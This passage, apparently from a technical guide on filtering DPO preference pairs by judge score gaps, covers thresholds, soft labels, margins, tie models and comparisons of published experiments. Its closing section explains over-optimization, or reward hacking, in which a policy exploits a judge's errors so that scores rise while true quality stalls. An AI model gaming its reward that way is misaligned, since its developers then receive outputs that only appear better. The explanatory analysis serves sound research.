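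The next table applies the rule at temperature 1 to the eight candidates, A to H, from the pairing example. The last two columns show mislabelling, the share of pairs on which a person would disagree with the judge, for a calibrated judge and for the overconfident judge from the calibration example, whose slope was 0.49.

| Cut-off | Gap required | Pairs kept | Mislabelling, slope 1 | Mislabelling, slope 0.49 |
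|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 28 | 22% | 33% |
| 0.80 | 1.39 | 14 | 11% | 25% |
| 0.85 | 1.73 | 10 | 8% | 23% |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 6 | 5% | 19% |

Even at the strictest cut-off, the overconfident judge leaves almost as much mislabelling as the calibrated judge does with no cut-off. The sigmoid gives the true rate of agreement only if the temperature is 1 divided by the measured slope, which is about 2.0 for a slope of 0.49. At that temperature, only the pair A over H passes a cut-off of 0.85.

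The filter also changes which outputs appear in the pairs. At 0.90, the six remaining pairs are A over F, G and H, and B, C and D over H. Four of the six reject H, so the policy mostly learns to avoid outputs like H, even if it rarely produces them. E no longer appears in any pair. D is only slightly better than average and lost three of its seven comparisons in the full set, but it now appears only as a winner. Developers can limit this imbalance by capping the number of pairs in which an output may appear.

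### Effects across prompts

A fixed threshold removes prompts whose candidates all score about the same. These include easy prompts the policy always answers well and hard ones it always gets wrong. Khaki and colleagues applied the 0.90 cut-off to 12,193 questions from WebGPT, a dataset of long-form question answering, using a reward model trained only on that dataset. This left 3,449 pairs, so at least 71.7% of the questions contributed no pairs.

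Prompts with widely spread scores contribute many pairs. If eight of the 16 outputs are good and the other eight are bad, the prompt can supply 64 pairs, as many as 64 prompts with one usable pair each. Capping the number of pairs per prompt, or dividing each pair's weight by the number of pairs from its prompt, prevents such prompts from having this much influence on training.

When developers pair only the best output with the worst, a prompt stays in the dataset only if the gap between those two scores meets the threshold. With eight candidates and normally distributed scores, the expected gap is 2.8 standard deviations, so a threshold of 1.73 typically removes prompts whose scores have a standard deviation below about 0.6. Drawing more candidates brings some of these prompts back, but with lower-scoring rejected outputs.

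A threshold can also change which models wrote the outputs in the training set. In a separate set of runs, Tsai and colleagues varied the minimum gap between GPT-4o's ratings from one to five points.

| Minimum gap | Pairs | Average rating, chosen | Average rating, rejected | Both outputs from the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 148,764 | 5.78 | 3.70 | 53% |
| 2 | 55,402 | 5.81 | 3.39 | 46% |
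| 3 | 24,926 | 5.79 | 2.01 | 35% |
| 4 | 13,575 | 5.82 | 1.42 | 28% |
| 5 | 1,815 | 5.97 | 0.92 | 14% |

The chosen outputs were already close to the maximum rating of 6, so a stricter threshold mainly selected worse rejected outputs. It also raised the share of pairs in which GPT-4o wrote one of the outputs. In these runs, the chosen output could come from either source, which limits the risk that the source reveals which output was chosen.

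A higher threshold may also increase length differences. Suppose the difference in length between two outputs has a standard deviation of 100 words and a correlation of 0.3 with the difference in their scores. If the relation is linear, the chosen output is on average 30 words longer at a score gap of one standard deviation and 60 words longer at two. A higher threshold therefore makes length a better predictor of which output was chosen, even though the judge's bias hasn't changed. Other effects can outweigh this one. In Tsai and colleagues' experiment, the average length of the trained policy's answers fell from 2,978 characters to 2,542 as the threshold rose, perhaps partly because more of the chosen outputs were GPT-4o's shorter responses.

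Developers can only find such changes if they record what they discard. Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues (2026) describe CuratorKIT, an open-source library that saves every rejected sample with the reason for its rejection. The library can also restore a target mix of categories by removing samples from overrepresented ones, and it warns when a category falls short. For preference pairs, the record of each discarded pair should include the score gap, the type of task and the lengths of both responses.

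### Absolute, per-prompt and percentile thresholds

A cut-off chosen for one reward model can't be reused with another. Khaki and colleagues compared the WebGPT-only reward model with one of the same architecture trained on several preference datasets. On the same questions, a cut-off of 0.85 kept 11,458 pairs with the first model and 33,755 with the second. Lowering the first model's cut-off to 0.80 brought its total to 29,698, close to the second's.

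Khaki and colleagues attribute the difference to the quality of the reward model, since a better one can separate good outputs from bad ones more widely. But a wider spread isn't by itself evidence of accuracy, because doubling all of a judge's scores doubles every gap without changing the ranking. Developers can compare a threshold across two judges only if they have measured how often people agree with each judge at that gap.

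An *absolute* threshold requires the same score gap for every prompt. *DharmaOCR* (2026), which reads text from documents, requires a gap of 200 points when at least one of the two outputs scores 900 or more. *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) combines a minimum gap in safety scores with a minimum standard for the chosen output, so that the policy doesn't learn to prefer a harmful answer just because the alternative was worse. With a calibrated judge, an absolute threshold limits the error rate directly, but the number of pairs that remain depends on the data.

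A *per-prompt* threshold compares the gap with the spread of scores for that prompt, for example by requiring a gap of at least two standard deviations. This keeps many more prompts in the dataset, including those whose outputs all have nearly the same score. If a second prompt had the same eight scores as the example but ten times closer together, its best and worst outputs would still be three standard deviations apart and would pass the threshold. But the gap between them would be only 0.39, and a person would agree with a calibrated judge about such a pair 60% of the time.

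A *percentile* threshold keeps a fixed share of pairs, such as the 30% with the largest gaps. It gives a predictable dataset size and isn't affected by rescaling the scores, but it keeps 30% even if the judge's scores are random. Developers can apply it within each type of task to preserve the mix of tasks. *P²-DPO* (2026), a method for reducing hallucinations, keeps the central 95% of pairs, ranked by the difference between the reference model's log-probabilities for the two outputs. This filters on how difficult a pair is to learn and doesn't remove near-ties in a judge's scores.

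An absolute threshold is the best default for a judge with a measured slope because it is the only one of the three that controls label quality. Percentiles are more useful when nobody has calibrated the judge, or to limit dataset size after an absolute threshold has removed the unreliable pairs.

### Alternatives to discarding pairs

Developers can also keep the near-ties and change how the policy learns from them. In the formulas below, *z* is the implicit reward gap and *p* is the probability that a person agrees with the judge's ordering, taken from the calibration curve. The table compares the methods on a near-tie with *p* = 0.55 and a clear pair with *p* = 0.95. The starting weight is how strongly each pair affects the policy at the start of training, and the last column gives the implicit gap at which a pair stops affecting it.

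| Method | Starting weight, near-tie | Starting weight, clear pair | Stops at (near-tie / clear) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | 0.50 | 0.50 | never / never |
| Cut-off at 0.85 | 0 | 0.50 | – / never |
| Soft labels | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.20 / 2.94 |
| Reliability weighting | 0.05 | 0.45 | never / never |
| Required margin | 0.55 | 0.95 | never / never |
| Tie model | 0 | 0.75 | 0 / never |

**Soft labels** replace the hard label with the probability itself:

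$$L_{\text{soft}} = -p\log\sigma(z) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-z)$$

The gradient weight is *p* − σ(*z*), which reaches zero at the ideal gap. Fisch and colleagues use a related loss, the squared difference between the implicit reward gap and the reward model's score gap. It performed about as well as DPO on unbiased preference data and better on biased data, especially when they trained against several reward models to allow for errors in any one of them.

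A policy can match preferences more accurately and still write worse text. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) compares three losses on pairs of plans for everyday activities, many of them labelled with a preference probability between 70% and 90%. A language model, PaLM 2-L, provided the labels and judged the results. The policy beat GPT-4's plans 66% of the time after standard DPO but only 36% after training with soft labels. Yet soft labels gave the best average accuracy at predicting which of two outputs the judge would prefer. They are therefore a better choice than a cut-off if developers plan to use the policy's implicit rewards to rank outputs later, but they are risky if developers only want better outputs.

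**Reliability weighting** makes uncertain pairs push less without setting a target for the gap. The same paper proposes

$$L_{\text{weighted}} = -\log\sigma\big((2p-1)z\big)$$

which starts with exactly the same weights as soft labels but keeps widening the gap. It won 72% of the comparisons with GPT-4. Its best β was 0.3, against 0.1 for standard DPO, because the factor 2*p* − 1 shrinks all the updates. Weighting should beat a cut-off when most pairs are moderately reliable, so that a strict threshold would discard much of the data. When most pairs are clear, the two methods train on nearly the same signal. A cut-off also saves computation, since a near-tie with a tenth of the usual influence takes as long to process as any other pair.

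In *Margin Adaptive DPO*, Rho (2025) recommends the opposite, giving more weight to pairs with small gaps on the grounds that subtle preferences are the most informative. The method weights each pair by σ(*c* × gap)/σ(gap), where *c* is above 1 for small gaps and below 1 for large ones. It beat standard DPO on summaries, but people had labeled those pairs, so a small gap could mean that the reward model had missed a difference the annotators saw. When the reward model supplies both the label and the gap, there is no independent evidence of such a difference. The formula is also less extreme than the advice suggests, because the weight always lies between 0.5 and 2 for positive gaps. It approaches 1 as the gap approaches zero, so the closest pairs get almost no extra weight.

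Another kind of weighting looks for wrong labels during training. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, use the loss

$$L_{\text{reliability}} = -\log\big(w\,\sigma(z) + (1-w)\,\sigma(-z)\big)$$

plus a penalty that keeps *w* at 1 unless the policy clearly disagrees with the label. A weight of 0.5 makes the pair uninformative, and a weight of 0 reverses it. With 10–30% of labels flipped, the win rate did not fall as the share of flips grew. This method can correct errors at large gaps, which a cut-off cannot remove, but it is no help with near-ties. Luo and colleagues show that even with perfect knowledge of the true gap, the chance of misjudging whether a single label has been flipped is at least 1/(1 + exp(|gap|)) when both cases are equally likely. That is 45% at a gap of 0.2. Nor should developers expect it to fix a consistent bias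 of the judge, because the policy will learn the bias and agree with the wrong labels.

**A required margin** subtracts a number *m* from the implicit reward gap:

$$L_{\text{margin}} = -\log\sigma(z-m)$$

If *m* grows with the score gap, the policy has to separate clear pairs further. In the table, *m* is the ideal gap, ln(*p*/(1−*p*)). The near-tie still pushes the policy more than half as hard as the clear pair does, so this loss works better with a cut-off than in place of one. It is useful when the pairs left after the cut-off range from fairly clear to very clear and developers want to treat them differently.

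A margin that doesn't fit the data can sharply lower the win rate. *ξ-DPO* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested fixed margins with SimPO, a DPO variant that needs no reference model. On pairs with small gaps, the win rate was 49.5% with a margin of 1 and 3.2% with a margin of 6. On pairs with large gaps, it stayed between 30% and 31.5%. The paper recommends choosing the target from percentiles of the gaps measured before training.

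*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) infers margins from judgments of which of two preferences is stronger, so it doesn't rely on the scale of the scores. The implicit reward gap of the weaker pair becomes the margin for the stronger one. When every pair appeared equally often as the stronger one, the policy got better at ranking responses in pairs with weak preferences but worse in pairs with strong ones. Sampling comparisons at random gave strong preferences more influence and produced better text, which is another reason not to give near-ties extra weight when the goal is good outputs.

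**A tie model** allows a third outcome besides a win for either output. In the version by Rao and Kupper from 1967, the probabilities are

$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma(z-\alpha), \qquad P(\text{tie}) = (e^{2\alpha}-1)\,\sigma(z-\alpha)\,\sigma(-z-\alpha)$$

Chen and colleagues set α to ln 3, or 1.10, so that equally good outputs tie half the time. Training on a tied pair pulls the implicit reward gap toward zero. With this loss, adding near-ties no longer harmed translation or summarization. The policy performed about as well as one trained with standard DPO on the clear pairs alone, and it stayed closer to the reference model. A tie model is therefore better than a cut-off when developers want to limit drift and the tied outputs really are equally good. If the judge missed a difference in quality, the loss trains the policy to ignore that difference too.

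### Choosing a first threshold

A cut-off is the simplest place to start, and developers can choose one before any DPO training:

1. Convert each score gap to a probability of agreement with the measured slope *k*, using separate slopes for different types of task if they differ.
2. For several thresholds, count the remaining pairs and the prompts that still have at least one. Estimate the error rate by averaging 1 − *p* over the remaining pairs.
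3. Start at the gap where agreement is 80%, which is 1.39/*k*. For a slope of 0.49 that is 2.8.
4. Cap the number of pairs per prompt and per output, then recount. Compare the task mix and the lengths of chosen and rejected outputs with those before filtering.
5. If too few pairs remain, draw more candidates for the prompts that dropped out, or lower the threshold and use reliability weighting. If the error rate is still too high, look for a better judge.

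The 80% agreement in step 3 is a starting point and hasn't been shown to be the best choice. At that level, two wrong labels in every ten pairs roughly cancel two right ones, which leaves a net signal from six pairs. At 55% agreement, the net signal comes from only one.

From 10,300 prompts about helpfulness, Khaki and colleagues kept 12,795 pairs with a cut-off of 0.90, 32,640 with 0.85 and 63,938 with 0.80. If their reward model had a slope of 1, lowering the cut-off from 0.90 to 0.80 would raise the error rate from at most 10% to at most 16% and provide five times as many pairs, which is probably worthwhile. If the slope were 0.49, about a quarter to a third of the added labels would be wrong, and it would be better to raise the threshold on the score gap to 2.8 and see whether enough pairs are left.

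## What experiments with thresholds have found

Several teams have trained policies with different thresholds and compared the results. They disagree about which threshold is best and how much the choice matters. Most of the disagreement comes from differences in how they set up their experiments.

### Lowering the cut-off in RS-DPO

In 2024, Khaki and colleagues tested RS-DPO on a Llama-2-7B policy that they had fine-tuned on 9,000 conversations. They took 10,300 helpfulness prompts from a dataset released by Anthropic and trained each policy for four epochs on the pairs that passed the filter.

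The experiments varied both the cut-off and the temperature, which together set the minimum score gap. The AlpacaEval win rates come from the benchmark's original version, which does not correct for length. In that version, GPT-4 compares each answer with one from an older model, text-davinci-003. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 grades answers to 80 two-turn questions from 1 to 10.

| Gap required | Cut-off, temperature | Pairs | AlpacaEval | MT-Bench |
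|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.20 | 0.90, 1.0 | 12,795 | 73.8% | 5.44 |
| 2.08 | 0.85, 1.2 | 16,160 | 71.3% | 5.43 |
| 1.91 | 0.85, 1.1 | 22,951 | 71.0% | 5.40 |
| 1.73 | 0.85, 1.0 | 32,640 | 74.2% | 5.49 |
| 1.56 | 0.85, 0.9 | 45,668 | 76.9% | 5.51 |
| 1.39 | 0.85, 0.8 | 63,796 | 77.3% | 5.31 |
| 1.39 | 0.80, 1.0 | 63,938 | 79.7% | 5.36 |

The win rate on AlpacaEval mostly rose as the threshold fell, while MT-Bench scores were highest at a gap of about 1.6 and lowest at 1.39. The two runs with a gap of 1.39 are almost the same experiment, yet their win rates differ by 2.3 points, which suggests how much results vary by chance. Khaki and colleagues used only 300 AlpacaEval questions, so each win rate has a standard error of about 2.5 points. The rise from 74.2% to 79.7% is only 1.6 times the standard error of the difference.

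They repeated the experiment on WebGPT questions with both reward models, the broad one trained on several datasets and the narrow one trained only on WebGPT. The next table gives AlpacaEval win rates and includes other ways of using the same scores.

| Training | Anthropic prompts, broad reward model | WebGPT prompts, broad reward model | WebGPT prompts, narrow reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 60.2% | 60.2% | 60.2% |
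| Best against random | 70.0% | – | 69.9% |
| Best against worst | 72.5% | – | 69.2% |
| PPO | 69.2% | 69.8% | 65.2% |
| RS-DPO, cut-off 0.90 | 73.8% | 71.9% | 68.9% |
| RS-DPO, cut-off 0.85 | 74.2% | 74.9% | 72.3% |
| RS-DPO, cut-off 0.80 | 79.7% | 67.6% | 72.9% |

With the broad reward model, lowering the cut-off from 0.85 to 0.80 raised the win rate by 5.5 points on Anthropic's prompts and lowered it by 7.4 points on WebGPT's. Either change alone could be due to chance, but the difference between them, about 2.6 standard errors, is less likely to be. Khaki and colleagues suggest that the 70,510 WebGPT pairs were too many for training to converge and included too many poor ones. But training on the 63,938 pairs from Anthropic's prompts at the same cut-off gave the highest win rate of all. A threshold that works for one set of prompts may therefore fail on another, even with the same policy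 and reward model.

The narrow reward model seems to do best with a lower cut-off mostly because its score gaps are smaller, so fewer of its pairs pass a given cut-off. The two reward models gave similar results when they supplied similar numbers of pairs. The win rate was 72.3% with 11,458 pairs from the narrow model and 71.9% with 12,611 from the broad one. With about 30,000 pairs from each, it was 72.9% for the narrow model and 74.9% for the broad one.

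With a cut-off of 0.90, RS-DPO barely beat ordinary best-against-worst pairing on Anthropic's prompts, and it had 24% more pairs. When Khaki and colleagues cut its dataset to 10,300 pairs, the same number as best-against-worst had, it scored 5.37 on MT-Bench and best-against-worst scored 5.34. They did not run this control at 0.80, where RS-DPO trained the policy on six times as many pairs and for six times as many steps as best-against-worst, so the higher win rate could come from the extra training alone.

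The comparison with PPO is also uneven. Khaki and colleagues stored the policy and reward model at reduced precision during PPO to fit them in memory. They also stopped PPO after 150 to 200 updates, while RS-DPO with a threshold of 0.80 ran for about 4,000.

### Gap sizes compared at equal dataset size

He et al. used the 0-to-9 grades from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to build separate datasets of similar size from pairs whose grades differed by 1, by 2 or 3, and by 4 or more. Gaps of 2 or 3 gave the best policy. Its average over six benchmarks was 1.29 points higher than with a gap of 1 and 5.42 points higher than with gaps of 4 or more. The order was the same when Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct did the grading.

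This result supports setting an upper limit on the gap as well as a lower one. An ordinary threshold of 2 would also keep the pairs with gaps of 4 or more, which gave the worst policy. Every pair had a gap of at least 1, so the experiment did not test the effect of including ties in the training data.

He et al. suggest that large gaps lead to overfitting, but the pairs in their gap experiment also differed in other ways, and the experiment did not hold the chosen output's score constant. When they tested absolute scores and kept the distribution of gaps fixed, training on pairs whose chosen output scored 8 or 9 led to an average 9.35 points higher than training on pairs whose chosen output scored 6 or less. This effect was larger than any they found for the gap.

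The source of the outputs may also have mattered. Phi-3-mini, one of the 17 models that wrote them, received an average grade of 3.59, while the other models' averages ranged from 5.45 to 7.13. It probably wrote many of the rejected outputs in the pairs with large gaps, so the policy could lower the loss by learning to avoid Phi-3-mini's style.

This rule also helped less when added to a complete pipeline. With 14,000 pairs in each case, restricting the gap to 2 or 3 raised the average by 0.45 points, and then requiring a high grade for the chosen output raised it by another 1.36.

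In *RIP*, Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) treat a large gap as a sign of a bad prompt. They argue that unclear or flawed prompts produce outputs that vary widely in quality, some of them very poor. Their filter drops a prompt if its rejected output scores too low or is too short, or if the gap between the chosen and rejected outputs is too large. They trained better policies on the remaining prompts than on unfiltered data. A maximum gap is the opposite of a minimum gap, but a team can still require a gap large enough for a reliable label and discard prompts on which the policy's worst output is very bad.

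In experiments with image generators, pairs with large score gaps worked best. In *Towards Self-Improvement of Diffusion Models via Group Preference Optimization*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) generated four images per prompt, scored them with the reward model ImageReward, and trained with a version of DPO for image models. Training on only the pair with the largest gap from each prompt gave the fastest progress and the best final result. Training on only the pair with the smallest gap gave little improvement, and training on all six pairs came in between.

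This conflicts with the results for text less than it seems to. One model generated all four images, so the rejected images did not come mostly from a weaker model, and the worst of four is rarely an extreme failure. Using all pairs gives a larger dataset, with six pairs per prompt, but the policies trained on the largest and smallest gaps each had one pair per prompt. At that equal size, training on clear pairs worked much better than training on near-ties.

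The same paper shows with an example why training on all pairs can go wrong. Four images score 0.9, 0.1, 0.07 and 0.05. If every pair counts equally, the initial pushes on the images are in the ratio 3, 1, −1 and −3. Training therefore raises the probability of the second image, although it is hardly better than the worst. The paper's method instead weights each image by how many standard deviations its score is above or below the average. The weights are then about 1.7 for the best image and about −0.5 to −0.6 for the others.

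Training on all the data with this method worked better than training on the pairs with the largest score gaps. But dividing by the standard deviation has the same drawback as a per-prompt threshold, because it magnifies tiny differences between images that score almost the same.

### A sweep that made little difference

When Tsai and colleagues varied the minimum gap between GPT-4o's ratings, the resulting policies performed about equally well. The table gives length-controlled win rates against GPT-4o for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which scored 31.7% before this training.

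| Minimum gap | Pairs | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 148,764 | 36.6% |
| 2 | 55,402 | 37.7% |
| 3 | 24,926 | 39.0% |
| 4 | 13,575 | 37.4% |
| 5 | 1,815 | 38.1% |

The strictest threshold removed almost 99% of the pairs that the loosest one kept, yet the win rates span only 2.4 points. At 32 pairs per update, 1,815 pairs are enough for about 57 updates, not counting pairs reused from earlier rounds. A strict threshold can therefore save a lot of training time even if it doesn't produce a better policy. Developers must still generate and rate the outputs before they can filter them.

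The result may be flat partly because the threshold mostly changed the rejected outputs, while the chosen ones stayed close to the maximum rating. He and colleagues found a larger effect for the chosen grade, which fits this explanation. More reliable labels may also have made up for the data lost at strict thresholds.

The experiment ran each threshold only once, so it could not have detected small differences. Tsai and colleagues' full procedure also used a minimum gap of 2 but ran on different training scripts. It reached 43.9%, which was 6.2 points higher than the sweep's result with the same gap, so the implementation made more difference than the threshold did.

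Even the loosest threshold in the sweep removed ties, so the results don't show whether filtering is better than using all pairs. Tsai and colleagues note that the original paper on the method did compare large-gap pairs with all pairs and found that filtering helped.

### Filtering by the policy's own gap

A score gap measures how clearly the judge prefers one output, but not whether the policy already prefers it. If the policy does, it may learn little from the pair.

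Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, combine the two measures. At the exact solution that DPO is based on, the policy's implicit reward gap equals the judge's score gap. The difference between the two therefore measures how far the policy still has to move, which they call the *alignment potential* of the pair:

$$M = |\text{judge's score gap}| - |\text{policy's implicit reward gap}|$$

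The absolute values protect against mislabelled pairs. In one example, the reward model scored a wrong answer 6.2 points above the correct one, while the policy favored the correct answer by 5.5. Without absolute values, the result is 6.2 − (−5.5) = 11.7, nearly seven times the dataset's average, so the filter would rank this pair among the most useful. With them, the result is 6.2 − 5.5 = 0.7, below the average of 1.3 for that formula. GPT-4 also agreed with the reward model's labels more often on pairs selected with the absolute values than without them. However, the absolute values also give a low rank to pairs where the reward model is right and the policy is confidently wrong, which are the mistakes training should correct.

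DPO's implicit reward gap is zero for every pair before training, so Huang and colleagues use SimPO's gap instead, which is β times the difference between the outputs' average log-probabilities per token. This makes the formula usable but weakens its justification, which applies to DPO's own implicit reward. With SimPO's gap, β also controls the balance between the two terms, so developers have to tune it. The ranking depends almost entirely on the judge's gap when β is close to zero, and on the policy's when β is very large.

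Huang and colleagues used SimPO to train two policies on the 40% of pairs with the highest alignment potential in a dataset of about 60,000. Compared with training on a random 40%, this raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by 2.5 points for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 6.2 points for Gemma-2-9B. Selecting only for a large judge gap or only for a small policy gap also beat random selection, but by less.

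The advantage is less clear for standard DPO in their second experiment, which added 10,000 pairs to a starting set of the same size. The new pairs came either from ordinary UltraFeedback prompts or from prompts that the policy had rewritten, filtered by one of the measures. For Llama, the length-controlled win rates were 42.8% with alignment potential, 42.7% with ordinary prompts and 40.0% with the judge's gap alone. For Gemma, they were 63.9%, 62.6% and 63.3%. Because the prompts differed as well as the filter, the experiment doesn't directly test either measure, but it suggests that a team using DPO may not get the gains reported for SimPO.

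Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, select pairs using only the implicit reward gap and keep the 10% where it is smallest. They measure the gap with a model already trained with DPO, then train a different policy, Tulu3-Llama3.1-8B-SFT, on the selected pairs. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for four preference datasets.

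| Dataset | All pairs | Random 10% | Smallest implicit gaps, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 17.8% | 16.6% | 17.9% |
| Skywork | 18.1% | 19.6% | 20.6% |
| UltraFeedback | 18.4% | 17.5% | 18.4% |
| RLHFlow | 18.7% | 18.6% | 19.9% |

Selection beat a random sample of the same size on all four datasets, by 0.9 to 1.3 points. Most of the efficiency came from using less data, because a random tenth did almost as well as the full dataset on average. On the Skywork data, computing the gaps, selecting pairs and training took 83 minutes, compared with 126 minutes for training on the full dataset.

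Qi and colleagues argue that pairs with small implicit gaps have the largest gradients, so the policy learns most from them. But a pair's weight depends on its gap under the policy being trained, not under another model. They also rank pairs by signed gap, which puts the most negative gaps first, even though they describe negative gaps as undesirable because these suggest that the label is reversed. Their method would probably select a pair like Huang and colleagues' mislabelled example, which alignment potential would rank low.

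Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They split a dataset in half, train a model on each half with DPO, and compute its loss on the other half. They do this for three random splits and use each pair's average loss as a measure of its difficulty. Their method, Selective DPO, discards the hardest pairs. Because the loss is high when the implicit reward gap is small or negative, these are the kind of pairs that Qi and colleagues keep.

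On UltraFeedback, Gao and colleagues trained four policies with 7 to 9 billion parameters and repeated each run with three seeds. Training on the easiest half of the pairs gave better results than training on all of them. Ordering those pairs from easy to hard made little difference, so the gain came mainly from leaving out the hard ones. On AlpacaEval 2, their method, Selective DPO, reached a length-controlled win rate of 27.1% with a Mistral policy, against 15.1% for standard DPO, and 24.9% with a Llama policy, against 18.2%. The standard DPO figures come from another team's paper, so differences in set-up may explain part of the gap. Selective DPO also tends to produce longer answers.

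Gao and colleagues believe the hard pairs are too difficult for the policy to learn. As evidence that the labels are not the problem, they reversed the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs in a smaller dataset and saw no improvement. This shows that most of those labels are not wrong, but the pairs could still be near-ties whose labels are right only half the time, since reversing such labels would leave them right half the time. Their results for different model sizes are better evidence. The best share of the data to keep rose from 64% for a 3-billion-parameter policy to 81% for a 14-billion-parameter one. If label noise were the only problem, a larger policy would have little reason to benefit from harder pairs.

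The two methods may conflict less than they seem to, because they keep very different amounts of data. Discarding the hardest pairs can help, but not if only the easiest remain. Gao and colleagues found that keeping too few pairs leaves only the easiest, and the policy learns less from them. Qi and colleagues also tested a filter that favors large policy gaps, and when it kept 10% of the data, it did no better than random selection on any of the four datasets.

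For a team that labels pairs with a reward model, the policy's gap is most useful for finding pairs to inspect. When the reward model and an already aligned policy strongly disagree about a pair, one of them is wrong, and reading a few dozen such pairs should show which one usually is.

### Why the results disagree

A higher threshold changes the mix of prompts and sources. It also leaves fewer pairs and, with a fixed number of epochs, fewer training steps, and it can change how good the chosen outputs are. Any of these changes can raise or lower the win rate, and different experiments control for different ones.

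| Experiment | Equal number of pairs | Unfiltered or random control | Repeated runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| RS-DPO cut-offs | Only in one check, at 0.90 | Best against worst, best against random | One near-repeat |
| Gap of 1, 2–3, or 4 and above | Approximately | Only in the combined pipeline | With a second judge |
| Minimum gap from 1 to 5 | No | No | No |
| Alignment potential | Yes | Random 40% | Two policies |
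| Smallest implicit gaps | Yes | Random 10% and full dataset | Four datasets |
| Selective DPO | No, half against all | Full dataset | Three seeds |

The experiments also use different score scales, so readers can't tell whether two thresholds are equivalent without knowing how often each reward model agrees with people at each score gap.

Two designs separate the effects better. In the first, a team keeps the prompt and the chosen output fixed and varies only the rejected output. With the eight candidates from the pairing example, one dataset would contain A over C (a gap of 0.9), another A over E (2.0) and a third A over H (3.9). Every prompt appears once in each dataset, so differences between the trained policies can't come from the number of pairs, the prompts or the quality of the chosen outputs. Xiao and colleagues used this design to show that the worst of several hundred outputs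 is a poor choice for the rejected one.

He and colleagues did the reverse, varying the quality of the chosen output while keeping the distribution of gaps fixed. Neither design shows how well a particular threshold will work in practice, because a real threshold also removes prompts.

### A sweep for choosing a threshold

A team with its own policy and judge can test thresholds directly. The following sweep compares three thresholds with an unfiltered control.

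1. Generate and score the candidates once, and build the pairs with the same rule for all four datasets. Set the thresholds where agreement with people is 70%, 80% and 90%. For a judge with a slope of 0.49, these are gaps of 1.7, 2.8 and 4.5.
2. Count the pairs that pass the strictest threshold. If 8,000 remain, draw 8,000 at random from the pairs that pass each of the other thresholds, and 8,000 from all pairs for the control. The control must include near-ties.
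3. Train a policy on each dataset with the same number of steps, learning rate and β. One pass through 8,000 pairs at 32 per update takes 250 steps.
4. Repeat everything with at least three seeds. Draw a new random sample each time where there are pairs to spare, so that the results also reflect the luck of the draw.
5. Compare the policies on prompts that were not in the training set, using a judge other than the one that labelled the pairs. Record the length of their answers as well.

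This makes twelve runs. Qi and colleagues' run with about 7,700 pairs selected from the Skywork data took 83 minutes, including selection. Twelve runs of that size would take less than 17 hours on similar hardware.

With three seeds, an experiment can detect only fairly large effects. If win rates vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, two thresholds must differ by about 2.8 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Using six seeds lowers the required difference to about 1.8 points. The whole range in Tsai and colleagues' sweep was 2.4 points, so a team that finds differences of that size with three seeds should treat the thresholds as tied.

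Comparing datasets of equal size shows whether filtering improves the average pair, but in practice a lower threshold also provides more pairs. The team should therefore train models again with the best threshold and with the control, using several seeds and all the pairs available to each. If the threshold does better both times, the team can use it. If it does better only at equal size, the extra data makes up for the noisier labels, and the team can either lower the threshold or generate more candidates so that more pairs pass it. If the control does as well at equal size, filtering isn't improving the labels enough to matter, and a threshold would only save training time.

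## How training exploits the judge's errors

A judge's score can keep rising during training after true quality has stopped improving or started to fall. This is called over-optimization, though papers often call it reward hacking, especially when the policy has found a specific flaw in the judge. Errors matter only if they change which outputs training favors. Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that a judge that adds the same amount to every score is harmless because the ranking stays the same.

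Other errors reach the policy in four ways. Choosing the highest-scoring output tends to favor outputs that the judge has overrated. DPO amplifies any feature that is more common among the chosen outputs than among the rejected ones. It can also raise the probability of outputs that appear in no pair. When developers train in rounds, each later round's candidates come from a policy that has already learned from the judge's earlier mistakes.

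### Selection picks overrated outputs

Suppose a judge's score is an output's true quality plus an unrelated error, and that quality and error are each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The scores have a standard deviation of 1.41. If the highest-scoring of five candidates is chosen and the lowest-scoring is rejected, their scores differ on average by 2.33 standard deviations, or 3.29 points. Quality and error contribute equally to the spread of the scores, so only half of that gap, 1.64 points, is a difference in quality. On average, the judge has overrated the chosen output by 0.82 points and underrated the rejected one by the same amount.

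Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule. If quality *q* and error *e* are independent and normally distributed, and both average zero, the expected quality of an output with score *s* is

$$E[q \mid s] = s \cdot \frac{\text{Var}(q)}{\text{Var}(q)+\text{Var}(e)}$$

The table applies it to the best and worst of five candidates.

| Standard deviation of the judge's error | Average score gap | Average quality gap |
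|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.33 | 2.33 |
| 0.5 | 2.60 | 2.08 |
| 1 | 3.29 | 1.64 |
| 2 | 5.20 | 1.04 |

A less accurate judge produces wider score gaps and worse pairs, so wide gaps aren't evidence that a dataset is good. Most of the labels can still be correct. When the judge's error has a standard deviation of 1, the judge ranks the worse output higher in only about 5% of pairs with a score gap of 3.29.

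Averaging several judges reduces the part of the error that they don't share. The average of four judges with unrelated errors of 1 is as accurate as one judge with an error of 0.5, which raises the quality gap from 1.64 to 2.08. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the gap only reaches 1.83. If all four overrate the same feature, averaging doesn't reduce that error, so judges trained on different data should help more than copies of one judge.

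In this model, drawing more candidates never lowers quality. With 100 candidates, the score gap grows to 7.09 and the quality gap to 3.55, so half of the extra score reflects better quality and the rest comes from the judge's errors.

### The reward-model scaling laws

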